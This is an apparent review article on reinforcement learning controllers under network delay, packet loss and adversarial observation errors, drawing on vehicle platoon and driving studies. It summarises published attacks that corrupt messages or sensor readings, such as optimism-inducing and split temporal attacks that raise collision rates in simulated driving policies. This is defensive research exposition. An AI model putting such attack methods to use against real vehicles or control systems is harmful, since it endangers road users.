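With steps of 0.1 seconds, a half-second delay means k = 5. The car now has the old gap, the old closing speed and its last five braking commands, so it can distinguish the two cases above. The enlarged state satisfies the Markov assumption again, and an optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the delayed one.

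The enlarged state doesn't always determine the present exactly, because chance also affects the system. It determines a belief, a probability distribution over the possible current states. For a delay of two steps, the calculation is:

belief in sₜ = Σ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × P(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₂)

Here P is the probability of moving from one state to the next under a given action, and the sum runs over every state the system could have passed through in between.

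The drawback is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the delay. If S is the set of states, A the set of actions and k the delay in steps, the enlarged space is S × Aᵏ. A controller that can brake, hold speed or accelerate has 3⁵ = 243 action histories for every state when k is 5, 59,049 when k is 10, and about 3.5 billion when k is 20. A neural network can easily read the input, which grows by only one action per step of delay. But training can visit only a tiny fraction of the combinations, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

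*CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Practical methods reduce the burden. Lee and colleagues use one in which the policy reads the enlarged state, while the network that estimates future rewards during training uses ordinary states.

The following car also cannot use its past actions to detect events outside itself. It can calculate from them how much it has slowed, but if the lead car braked 0.2 seconds ago and the link takes half a second, the follower's inputs do not yet contain any information about the braking. The remaining way to protect against this delay is to keep a longer gap between the cars.

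### Random delays and missing observations

The enlarged state above has a fixed length, which random delays disrupt. Lee and colleagues restore it by treating every reading as if it had the maximum delay. If delays vary between one and ten steps, the software holds each reading until it is ten steps old, so the policy faces a constant delay of ten. In their tests, performance was nearly identical to that under a real constant delay of the maximum length. This makes training simpler, but it treats a link that is usually fast and occasionally slow as always slow. The method also needs a known maximum delay, so it doesn't cover messages that never arrive.

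Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, avoid having to wait out the worst-case delay. For each observation, their remote policy sends back a table of actions. Each row is for a different arrival time, and the later columns contain actions to use if no further message arrives. A small program on the machine picks the row that matches the actual delay. It discards any table that arrives after a newer one, and repeats the last action if the planned actions run out. In simulated walking and running tasks, with artificial delays and delays recorded on Wi-Fi, the method earned the highest average reward in all but one benchmark. It works particularly well when successive delays are similar. However, the machine still follows a plan the policy made before it knew about any new event.

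Readings can also arrive out of order. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) explains that this is harmless if each reading contains the full state, because the policy can use the newest and ignore older ones. The order matters when readings are incomplete. A single distance measurement, for instance, doesn't show how fast the gap is closing, so an older measurement that arrives late still adds information. The paper's method uses the timing of such readings to incorporate them correctly into the belief, which is the estimate of the current state.

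The same reasoning applies when observations go missing, except that the length of the history varies. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study problems in which the chosen action affects whether an observation arrives, as when a doctor decides whether to order a test. They show that the last observed state and all the actions since contain everything relevant to the present state. This result assumes that each observation that arrives is complete and correct.

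The belief becomes less precise the longer the follower goes without a message. In the braking example, suppose the last message showed a 40 m gap and equal speeds, and the lead car may have braked since then at up to 6 m/s². If the follower holds its speed, the gap could be anywhere from 37 to 40 m after one second, 28 to 40 m after two, and 13 to 40 m after three. A careful policy would slow down as this time grows, even though no message has reported danger. It can do this only if its input includes the age of the last reading.

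### Training on a realistic network

Purves and Liò tested how much it helps to train a policy on a network with realistic faults. In their main task, CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and the score is the number of steps before failure, up to 500. The simulated cart ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and a real network connected it to the desktop computer that ran the policy.

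They trained ten policies in each of three ways: with no network effects, with a fixed delay of 50 ms, and with a simulated Wi-Fi link that had an average delay of 30 ms, jitter of 10 ms and 2 per cent packet loss. The team created the degraded Wi-Fi in the last column by adding faults to a real connection, giving it an average delay of 80 ms, jitter of 40 ms and 10 per cent packet loss. The table shows average scores.

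| Training | No network | Wired link | Normal Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network effects | 495 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
| Fixed delay | 482 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| Delay, jitter and loss | 476 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

Policies trained without network effects lost 81 per cent of their score on degraded Wi-Fi. Those trained with all three effects lost 21 per cent, but they scored slightly lower on a perfect connection. The benefit was smaller in a second task, where the policy had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid of squares. Its success rate on degraded Wi-Fi was 44 per cent after ordinary training and 74 per cent after training with network effects.

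The first group scored lower on the wired link (288) than on simulated Wi-Fi with a 30 ms delay (310), even though the wired link had a delay of about 2 ms and no packet loss. Something other than network delay and loss probably accounts for part of the drop, perhaps the timing of programs running on two separate computers.

Purves and Liò also conclude that jitter and packet loss do more damage than constant delay, but their evidence is weaker. They trained further policies on one effect at a time and tested all of them on degraded Wi-Fi. The average scores were 275 after training with a fixed delay, 308 with loss and 315 with random delay. These scores measure which training best prepares a policy for one network, not which fault does the most damage. The fixed-delay score is also 57 points higher than the 218 in the main results, although both describe training with a constant 50 ms delay,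 and that gap is larger than any difference among the three scores.

### Remote control when losses come in bursts

Wireless links tend to lose messages in clusters, for example while a vehicle passes behind a building. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (Talli, Mason and colleagues, 2025) represents this with the Gilbert-Elliott model, in which a channel switches at random between a good and a bad condition. In the paper's harsher version, the channel loses 1 per cent of messages in the good condition and 70 per cent in the bad one, and a bad period lasts ten messages on average.

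These settings give an average loss of about 7 per cent. If each message were lost independently at that rate, the chance of losing any given five in a row would be about two in a million. When losses come in bursts, it is about one in a hundred. For the platoon, which sends ten messages a second, five lost messages amount to the half-second outage in the braking example. An average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to safety without information about how the losses cluster.

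Talli and colleagues compared two remote controllers on 25 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a human figure walk. One used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other used their own method, HR3L. In HR3L, the sender compresses each state into a short list of features and gives the receiver a simple model of how actions change those features. When a message goes missing, the receiver uses the model to update its last estimate.

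Packet loss reduced PPO's reward by more than 30 per cent in 10 of the 25 tasks, while HR3L's reward fell by less than 5 per cent in nine of those ten. With fixed delays of 10 to 30 ms, PPO's reward was on average 35 to 45 per cent below that of the better method on a perfect channel. With delays recorded in a 5G hardware test, it was 80 per cent below. Delay does not explain the whole gap, because HR3L also scored about 13 per cent higher than PPO on a perfect channel. However, HR3L failed to learn properly in three tasks.

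The PPO controllers did not perform well, even though they had trained under the same conditions and, for the fixed delays, their input included the past actions, a fix that works in theory. Purves and Liò had more success with PPO, but on simpler tasks and with policies that had several past observations or a learned memory.

### Platoons under delay and loss

In a platoon, an error can also spread from car to car. If each follower overreacts slightly to the one ahead, a gentle slowdown at the front becomes hard braking at the back. Engineers call a platoon string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass along the line.

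Xu and colleagues trained policies for a simulated platoon of six vehicles. The leader drove at speeds recorded in stop-and-go traffic on a California motorway, and the other five learned to follow. Each policy's input included its past actions and the current delay, as in the repair for fixed delays. Another network selected which vehicles' messages to use, based on the vehicles' relevance and on which messages were getting through.

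The study's stability measure averages the squared errors in spacing and relative speed, so lower values are better. With a conventional controller designed for delay and loss, the value rose from 0.109 for the first follower to 0.312 for the last. With an earlier reinforcement learning method, it rose from 0.097 to 0.221. With the new method, it rose only from 0.086 to 0.103, so the last car followed almost as steadily as the first.

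These results concern steadiness and comfort, averaged over a whole run, so they are weak evidence about collisions. A long burst of lost messages during hard braking matters most for safety but would barely change the average.

Ignoring messages altogether can also lead a policy to choose unsafe actions more often. *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trained driving policies with random message delays and ran them on physical vehicles. A separate safety layer overrode any action it classified as unsafe. It overrode the policy 18.7 per cent of the time when the vehicles could not communicate and 11.4 per cent when they could.

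### Corrupted messages from teammates

An attacker can do more harm than a poor connection by choosing which messages to change and when. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied this in *Finding the Weakest Link*, using teams of simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker had full knowledge of the policies' internal parameters (white-box access). At each attacked step, it changed some of the messages that one agent received, but not that agent's own observations of its surroundings.

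The study's most dangerous case was a road network with four junctions and up to 20 cars. Each car could only stop or go, and could see only a short distance. The team compared cars that shared everything they observed with cars that learned to send one of four messages, each consisting of two numbers. The table shows the average number of collisions per run under the most harmful attack at each frequency.

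| Share of steps under attack | Shared observations | Short learned messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| About 25% | 13.6 | 0.44 |
| About 50% | 18.0 | 0.51 |
| About 75% | 22.0 | 0.67 |

The harm an attack did depended heavily on its timing. One attack on the shared observations changed the victim's action every time it struck, yet collisions stayed at about 0.17, presumably because it struck when either action was safe.

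Short messages look much safer in this table at least partly because of the limit on the attacker. The attacker could move each message a distance of at most 1, and the four valid messages are at least 2 apart, so it could never turn one valid message into another. A forger who sends "go" in place of "stop" faces no such limit. Standen and colleagues treat inserting new messages as a separate type of attack, which their results don't cover.

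Some of their attacks also improved the team's performance in a navigation task. They take this as a sign that the policies were less well trained than their method assumed.

Several defences rely on a team receiving many messages. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) has the policy make several decisions, each using a different subset of the messages, and then combines them. This method has a mathematical guarantee under certain conditions. Such a vote helps when most subsets are free of false messages, so it offers little to a car that receives messages from only one other vehicle. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes another approach, in which one component flags suspicious messages and another tries to reconstruct the originals.

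### What message authentication prevents

Cryptography can stop many forgeries before they reach the policy. In message authentication, the sender attaches a short tag computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks that the tag matches the message. Anyone who alters the message in transit would need the key to produce a new valid tag. Devices inside one machine can share a secret key. Vehicles that have never communicated before can use digital signatures, which the sender creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

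Authenticating messages would block an attacker who alters teammates' messages on the radio link, provided the attacker has no valid key. It doesn't stop replay by itself, because an old message still has a valid tag. To prevent replay, the sender adds a counter or timestamp that the tag also covers, and the receiver rejects messages that are repeated or too old. The receiver then also rejects genuine messages that the network has delayed too long, so they are lost. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming, which stops messages from arriving.

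A valid tag shows that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the reading was right. Suppose the lead car's speed sensor freezes at 25 m/s just before the car brakes. Its computer puts 25 m/s in the message, adds a correct tag and sends it on time. The follower verifies the tag and accepts the value. If it has no other information about the car ahead, it crashes at 22 m/s, as it would with a frozen link. A false value also passes the check if a spoofed satellite signal has shifted the sender's position, or if malicious software changes the reading before the computer adds the tag. False measurements in power grids and false vehicle reports at traffic signals can pass in the same way.

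To catch such errors, the receiver has to compare the message with other evidence, such as its own radar or the sender's behaviour. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) describes agents that learn to predict one another's actions and raise an alarm when a teammate keeps doing things they considered unlikely. This works regardless of whose key signed the messages. However, it detects a false observation only after the affected agent has begun to act on it, and an attacker who knows the predictions and the alarm threshold can try to stay just below that threshold.

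## Why can a small observation error cause a large loss?

An observation error much smaller than the earlier example of a gap that reads 20 m too long can still make a controller fail if it comes at a critical moment or always points in the harmful direction. Researchers analyse the worst case with a mathematical model in which an imaginary adversary chooses every error.

### The state-adversarial decision process

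The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the discount factor γ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. Each step works as follows:

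1. The system is in a true state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation o from an allowed set B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action a, based only on o.
4. The reward and the next state depend on s and a, as they would without an adversary.

The adversary can only choose observations from the set B(s). If a distance sensor is accurate to within 2 m and the true gap is 40 m, B(s) contains every reading from 38 to 42 m. Experiments usually set a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), so that B(s) contains every observation within a distance ε of the true state.

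The adversary can represent the worst possible measurement noise or estimation error as well as a person. On average, a policy will therefore score at least as well under any other errors within the same limits as it does against the worst adversary.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst adversary satisfies this equation:

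V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The square bracket contains the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The two sums average this quantity over the possible next states and over the actions the policy might choose after observing o. The adversary picks the observation o that makes this average lowest. The false observation affects only the choice of action, π(a | o).

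This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. A computer can solve it by starting with any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Zhang and colleagues also show that finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP. The adversary's actions are the observations it can show the controller, and its reward is the negative of the controller's reward. An attacker can therefore train an adversary with standard reinforcement learning. Finding the best policy is harder, because the worst adversary changes whenever the policy does.

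### Why fixed observation probabilities miss the worst case

An older model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), already covers imperfect sensors. In a POMDP, each true state produces observations with known, fixed probabilities. For example, a sensor might read a true gap of 40 m as 40 m with a probability of 80 per cent, and as 38 m or 42 m with a probability of 10 per cent each. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading 42 m ten times in a row is one in ten billion.

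If a reading of 42 m makes the car brake too late, an adversary can show 42 m every time. If the developer changes the policy so that 38 m becomes the harmful reading, the adversary switches to 38 m. Fixed probabilities can't describe the adversary's readings, because the adversary chooses them based on the policy.

The two models coincide when the adversary stops adapting. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the controller then faces a POMDP, in which the best policy typically requires memory of past observations and actions.

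*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes an intermediate model, the robust POMDP, in which the observation probabilities are uncertain. This model is formally linked to games between two opponents. The paper also notes that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP with no time limit is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

### An optimal policy that earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues use a system with three states and two actions to show how the adversary changes the problem. The list of transitions in their appendix contains misprints, but the following rules reproduce their results.

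| True state | If the policy stays | If the policy moves on |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | Reward 0, remains in S₁ | Reward 1, goes to S₂ |
| S₂ | Reward 1, remains in S₂ | Reward 0, goes to S₃ |
| S₃ | Reward 1, remains in S₃ | Reward 0, goes to S₁ |

With correct observations, the best policy moves on in S₁ and stays in S₂ and S₃. It earns one point at every step, which adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

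Now suppose the adversary can report any state as any other. It reports S₁ as S₂, which makes the policy stay when it should move on, and reports S₂ and S₃ as S₁, which makes the policy move on when it should stay. Every action is wrong, so the policy receives no reward.

A policy that chooses each action with equal probability behaves the same way whatever it observes, so the adversary cannot influence it. It earns 50. The table shows the values for starting states S₁, S₂ and S₃.

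| Policy | Correct observations | Worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in S₁, otherwise stay | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Choose at random | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same observation. This example has eight such policies, and six of them take different actions after different observations. All six earn zero, because the adversary can always trigger the wrong action. Each of the other two, shown in the last two rows of the table, does worse than the random policy from at least one starting state. The example shows that an SA-MDP may have no deterministic policy that is at least as good as every random one, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one.

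It also shows that a policy that is best in every state may not exist. To earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, a policy has to stay after all three observations, because the adversary can show any of them there. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S₁. If a policy moves on with a probability of 10 per cent after every observation, its values from S₁, S₂ and S₃ are about 61, 66 and 63. With a probability of 1 per cent, they are about 43, 85 and 71. A developer would therefore have to decide which starting states matter most.

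The adversary in this example is unrealistically strong because it can report anything. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an example with small errors. An agent crosses a grid towards a target and has to avoid traps. The adversary can only report a cell next to the true one. The agent easily reaches the target with correct observations, but repeatedly runs into a trap under the worst adversary. Its policy is a table of actions, not a neural network, so the weakness comes from the policy itself. A route close to a trap is efficient, but an error of one cell can turn a correct move into a harmful one.

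### How much value can a policy lose?

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage, based on how much a false observation can change the policy's choice of action. They measure this change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.70 after a correct reading and 0.65 after a false one, and otherwise holds its speed. The distance is then 0.05.

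Let D be the largest such distance over all true states and all the observations allowed in them, and R the largest possible reward in absolute terms. The bound is:

largest loss of value ≤ α × D, where α = 2 × [1 + γ ÷ (1 − γ)²] × R

For a discount factor of 0.99, γ ÷ (1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times R. The total return is always between −100R and 100R, so no policy can lose more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below 200 ÷ 19,802, or about 1 per cent. If rewards are never negative, the threshold is about 0.5 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other discount factors.

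| Discount factor | Constant α | Largest possible loss | Bound is informative if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182R | 20R | 11% |
| 0.99 | 19,802R | 200R | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002R | 2,000R | 0.1% |

For a deterministic policy that chooses among a few actions, the bound is useful only if no allowed error changes the policy's action. If one reading in one state changes "brake" to "hold speed", D is 100 per cent.

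Small changes in probability can cause large losses, so the 1 per cent threshold is not just the result of a loose proof. Suppose a car receives one point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards. With correct observations it never crashes, so its value is 100. If false observations give it a 1 per cent chance of a fatal action at every step, its value falls to about 50. With a 0.1 per cent chance, its value falls by about 9 points, and the bound allows a loss of 19.8, about twice as much.

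The formula is still useful as a training target. The limit on the loss is proportional to D, so reducing D lowers the limit, and a D of zero guarantees no loss. The constant α doesn't depend on the policy, and estimating D only requires comparing the policy's outputs for nearby observations, without simulating long-term consequences. Zhang and colleagues derive a training penalty from this idea, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the same distance, measured state by state.

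But a low D doesn't make a policy good. In the three-state example, a policy that always stays has a D of zero, and it earns nothing from S₁ with or without an adversary. A car has to respond differently to a 5 m gap and a 25 m gap, so training can't remove every strong response to the observation. D is also a maximum over all states, whereas a training penalty covers only the states that come up in training.

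### Steep changes in the policy

A policy is steep where a small change in the observation produces a large change in the action. Some tasks require this. A car approaching a junction must either stop or go, so there has to be a point at which a slightly different reading reverses the decision.

A neural network's output can also change sharply with a small change in its input, even where the task doesn't require it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, prove that a small average error in training doesn't rule this out. Their proof concerns the Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. Many algorithms train a network to approximate this function and then choose the action with the highest estimated return. In the task Li and colleagues construct, the average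 error can be as small as desired and the policy can choose correctly in almost every state, yet every state has a nearby observation that leads the policy to choose a worse action.

For example, a policy might take gaps between 0 and 100 m as input and make the wrong choice in a strip 1 cm wide at every metre. It would be wrong for only 1 per cent of gaps, so it would score well in ordinary tests. But the nearest strip is never more than about half a metre away, so an adversary who can shift the reading by up to 0.5 m can trigger the wrong choice at any gap. Random sensor noise would hit a strip only about once in a hundred readings.

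In the example, the problem shrinks if the Q-function's largest error is small, not just its average error. The vulnerable states are then mostly those near a point where the best action actually changes. The theorem shows that such weaknesses can exist, but not how often real training produces them.

### Errors that grow from step to step

A wrong action changes the next true state, which changes the next observation and the next action. The effect of one error fades if the controller corrects small deviations, but it can grow exponentially if the controller amplifies them. For example, a deviation that doubles every five steps is about 1,000 times as large after 50 steps.

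Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth with the Lyapunov exponent λ. The gap between two runs that start almost identically changes roughly in proportion to e^(λt), so it grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. The study covered seven simulated tasks and three learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3).

In three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, policies trained with SAC and TD3 made small deviations shrink, while those trained with Dreamer V3 made them grow mildly. In the four more complex tasks, which involved a two-legged walker and a running figure, deviations grew under all three algorithms. Deviations neither grew nor shrank when the controller took no action, so the learned controllers affected the system's stability.

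In one walking task, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. The runs diverged substantially after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied significantly.

The experiment is limited as evidence about false observations because it changed the true state directly, whereas a false observation can affect the true state only by changing an action. The runs also stayed within a limited range of states, so their divergence does not necessarily mean failure. For example, two walkers can be at different points in their stride while both keep walking. But the divergence does make long-term behaviour hard to predict from imprecise sensors, even for a policy with a good average score.

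### States from which no action recovers

Some small errors cause a large loss without growing, because they occur when it is too late to correct them. A car at 25 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 25² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 52 m to stop. If a sensor overstates the distance to an obstacle by 2 m and the car starts braking with only 50 m left, it hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. The same error 200 m from the obstacle does no harm if an accurate reading follows.

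This is another reason why the worst case is hard to predict from average noise. An attacker can wait to introduce a 2 m error until the car has too little time to correct it, whereas a random error of that size will usually occur while there is still time.

### Losing reward and breaking a safety limit

So far, loss has meant a lower return. But a vehicle that arrives late and one that crashes can lose the same amount of reward, depending on how the developer weights the two outcomes. Safe reinforcement learning separates these outcomes with a constrained MDP, in which each step has a reward for progress and a separate cost for breaking a safety limit. The policy should maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold.

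In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy breaks the safety limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. An attacker can exploit this by choosing false observations that increase the reward, so that the controller performs its task better but becomes unsafe.

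The team tested this on simulated robots. In the Run tasks, a robot earned reward for moving fast and incurred a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earned reward for following a circle that was larger than the permitted area. All the attacks in a task had the same perturbation budget. The table shows average reward, then cost, for policies trained without a defence. The "changed actions" attack tries to change the policy's action as much as possible, but only when the robot is already at risk.

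| Task | No attack | Changed actions | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 / 0.2 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Ant, Run | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |

In the Car-Run task, the reward rose by 11 per cent while the cost went from almost zero to 184. Anyone who monitored only task performance would have seen an improvement. In Drone-Circle, by contrast, the two attacks that reduced reward most caused slightly less cost than the one that reduced it least, although the costs varied too much between runs for that ranking to be reliable.

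An attack that always changed actions as much as possible often lowered the reward without causing many violations. In the Car-Circle task, it caused fewer violations than random errors did. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot performing its task badly may also stay away from danger. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), Jiang, Liu and Kong state as a theorem that an attack that lowers reward does not guarantee a safety violation.

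Jiang and colleagues measure safety with a score that is positive while the system meets a requirement and negative while it violates the requirement. If the requirement must hold throughout a journey, the overall score is the lowest value at any moment. One bad second can therefore determine the score, whereas in a return, which adds up rewards over time, an hour of good driving can outweigh that second.

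Training for maximum reward can itself remove the safety margin. Liu and colleagues prove, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that the optimal policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit when there are "tempting" policies, which earn more reward but exceed the limit. If faster driving earns more reward, for example, the best permitted policy takes as much risk as the limit allows, so any error that raises the cost breaks the limit.

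They also derive a bound on the extra cost from one false observation:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε × [pC + γC ÷ (1 − γ)]

Here L measures how steep the policy is, ε is the perturbation budget, C is the largest cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step. Liu and colleagues conclude from p that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This advice is sensible, but the formula supports it only weakly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first term in the bracket is at most C, while the second is 99C regardless of the distance from unsafe states.

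Another bound covers errors at every step of a run. With the same discount factor and a threshold of zero, it is informative only if L × ε is below about 0.25 per cent, which is an even stricter condition than the one for the bound on lost reward.

### What changes when the assumptions do

Many of the negative results depend on policies without memory. In the three-state example, a controller that knows it starts in S₁ can move on once and then stay forever, which earns 100 whatever the adversary shows. This is dead reckoning based on the controller's own actions, and it works perfectly only because the example has no randomness.

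*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends the theory to policies that use past observations. Such a policy can detect and exploit patterns in the false readings, so it may collect more reward than any policy without memory. The paper presents what it describes as the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria in this setting. In such an equilibrium, neither the controller nor the adversary can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy alone.

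Li and colleagues keep the memoryless policy and restrict the adversary instead. In their model, false observations can't make one state look like another that requires a different best action. They prove that some deterministic policy is then best in every state, and that the same policy is optimal without an adversary. The three-state example breaks this condition, because the adversary can report S₁, where the policy should move on, as S₂, where it should stay.

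They argue that the restriction matters little in complex tasks, because states close to a change in the best action are rare. This is less reassuring for safety, because a car passes through such a state every time it approaches an obstacle, at the distance where it must begin to brake. Training also may not find an ideal policy, even when one exists. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same restricted model to study the conflict between ordinary performance and robustness when an algorithm optimises a policy.

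Another assumption is that the adversary gets a new error budget at every step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) sets one budget for the whole sequence and computes a guaranteed minimum for objectives that account for risk as well as the average. If the budget is 1 m and the total is the square root of the sum of squared errors, the adversary can use one error of 1 m or 100 errors of 0.1 m. A single budget suits occasional attacks better than permanent faults, because a constant bias of 20 m over 100 steps would need a budget of 200 m.

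A developer may also want to know how wrong a sensor can be before the loss becomes unacceptable. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* starts with a fixed policy and an acceptable loss, then searches for the largest change in the observation probabilities that keeps the loss within that limit. The result could serve as an accuracy requirement for the sensor. In the paper's formal definition of the problem, the change doesn't depend on the policy's memory, so it describes a drifting or badly modelled sensor better than an attacker who adapts to that memory.

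## How badly do driving policies fail in experiments?

In the most damaging experiments, false observations made trained driving policies crash or leave the track in a third to nearly all test runs. The researchers tested policies they had trained themselves or that others had released, using simulators and a small robot. Waymo and Tesla also train their driving software partly by reinforcement learning, but their public statements don't show how it would respond to the same errors.

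### Reinforcement learning in commercial driving software

The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) says in an August blog post that large-scale closed-loop simulation is essential for using reinforcement learning. In this kind of simulation, the traffic reacts to what the car does. If the simulator only replayed recorded traffic, other vehicles would carry on as before even when the car swerved in front of them, so a program learning by trial and error would see the wrong consequences.

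Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components built around a shared foundation model: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that evaluates its driving and looks for weaknesses. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates artificial camera and lidar images for the Simulator, and said that the Driver covers billions of virtual miles. According to these sources, Waymo uses reinforcement learning for training in simulation, but they don't specify which driving decisions it shapes, what the reward is, or how much of the Driver's final behaviour comes from it.

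Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance software, list an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of training the neural network, according to Electrek's reprint. The word "stage" implies that the network also learns in other ways. TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* reproduces two more specific entries. For small animals, Tesla concentrated this training on harder examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety". For complicated traffic lights, it used difficult examples from its customers' cars. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) shows that Tesla repeated the general entry in June, for version 14.3.4. In that entry, Tesla claims improvements in a wide variety of driving scenarios but gives no figures.

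In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo warns that its competitors are introducing risks by relying more on single end-to-end AI systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and the article doesn't compare how Waymo's system and end-to-end systems respond to sensor faults.

### Making a cruise controller too optimistic

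Early attacks on learned policies targeted Atari video games. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorts them by whether they disturb every step, disturb only selected steps, or lure the agent into a particular behaviour. In another early experiment, researchers blocked some of a learned driver's sensors in TORCS, a car-racing simulator.

*Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Lohrasbi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, introduced the Optimism Induction Attack against adaptive cruise control. The attack changes the observation so that a dangerous situation looks safe. The policy might then, for example, hold the car's speed when it should brake.

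An attack that changes the action as much as possible might make the car brake hard, which would be uncomfortable but often safe. Making the car too optimistic pushes it only towards the harmful error, much like the reward-raising attacks that Liu and colleagues tested.

Lohrasbi reports that the attack significantly impaired policies trained with state-of-the-art algorithms. The thesis abstract gives no perturbation budget or collision rate, and the university lists a two-year embargo on the thesis. The published evidence therefore shows how a cruise controller could fail under this attack, but not how often it would.

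### Old images combined with current speeds

A false observation can also consist entirely of readings that were once correct. In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) developed an attack called the split temporal adversary, which delays one of a driving policy's two inputs and leaves the other up to date. They tested it in the CARLA simulator, in dense traffic and clear weather. The policies chose the steering and throttle based on a front camera image and a set of numbers giving the car's speed and planned route.

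At each step, the adversary decides whether to attack and, if so, whether to replace the camera image or the numerical inputs. It substitutes the same input from ten steps earlier. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s toward a stationary obstacle and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. The old image then shows the obstacle 10 m further away than it is now, while the speed reading is current, and each input looks normal by itself.

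This experiment has no epsilon, because the size of the error depends on how much the scene has changed over the ten steps. The budget instead limits the adversary to 30 attacks in an episode of at most 50 steps.

Xiong and Chang call this a black-box attack because the adversary has no access to the policy's parameters. However, it receives the policy's inputs and the action the policy would take without the attack, and it trained against the frozen policy for 800,000 steps. To train that much, an attacker on the road would need a copy of the policy or a great deal of time with a car that runs it.

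The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. PPO and SAC are widely used learning algorithms. DARRL, which Xiong and Chang rebuilt for CARLA, trains driving policies to withstand worst-case false observations.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| One input delayed at random moments | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Both inputs delayed at random moments | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
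| Small calculated errors at chosen moments | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Split temporal adversary | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

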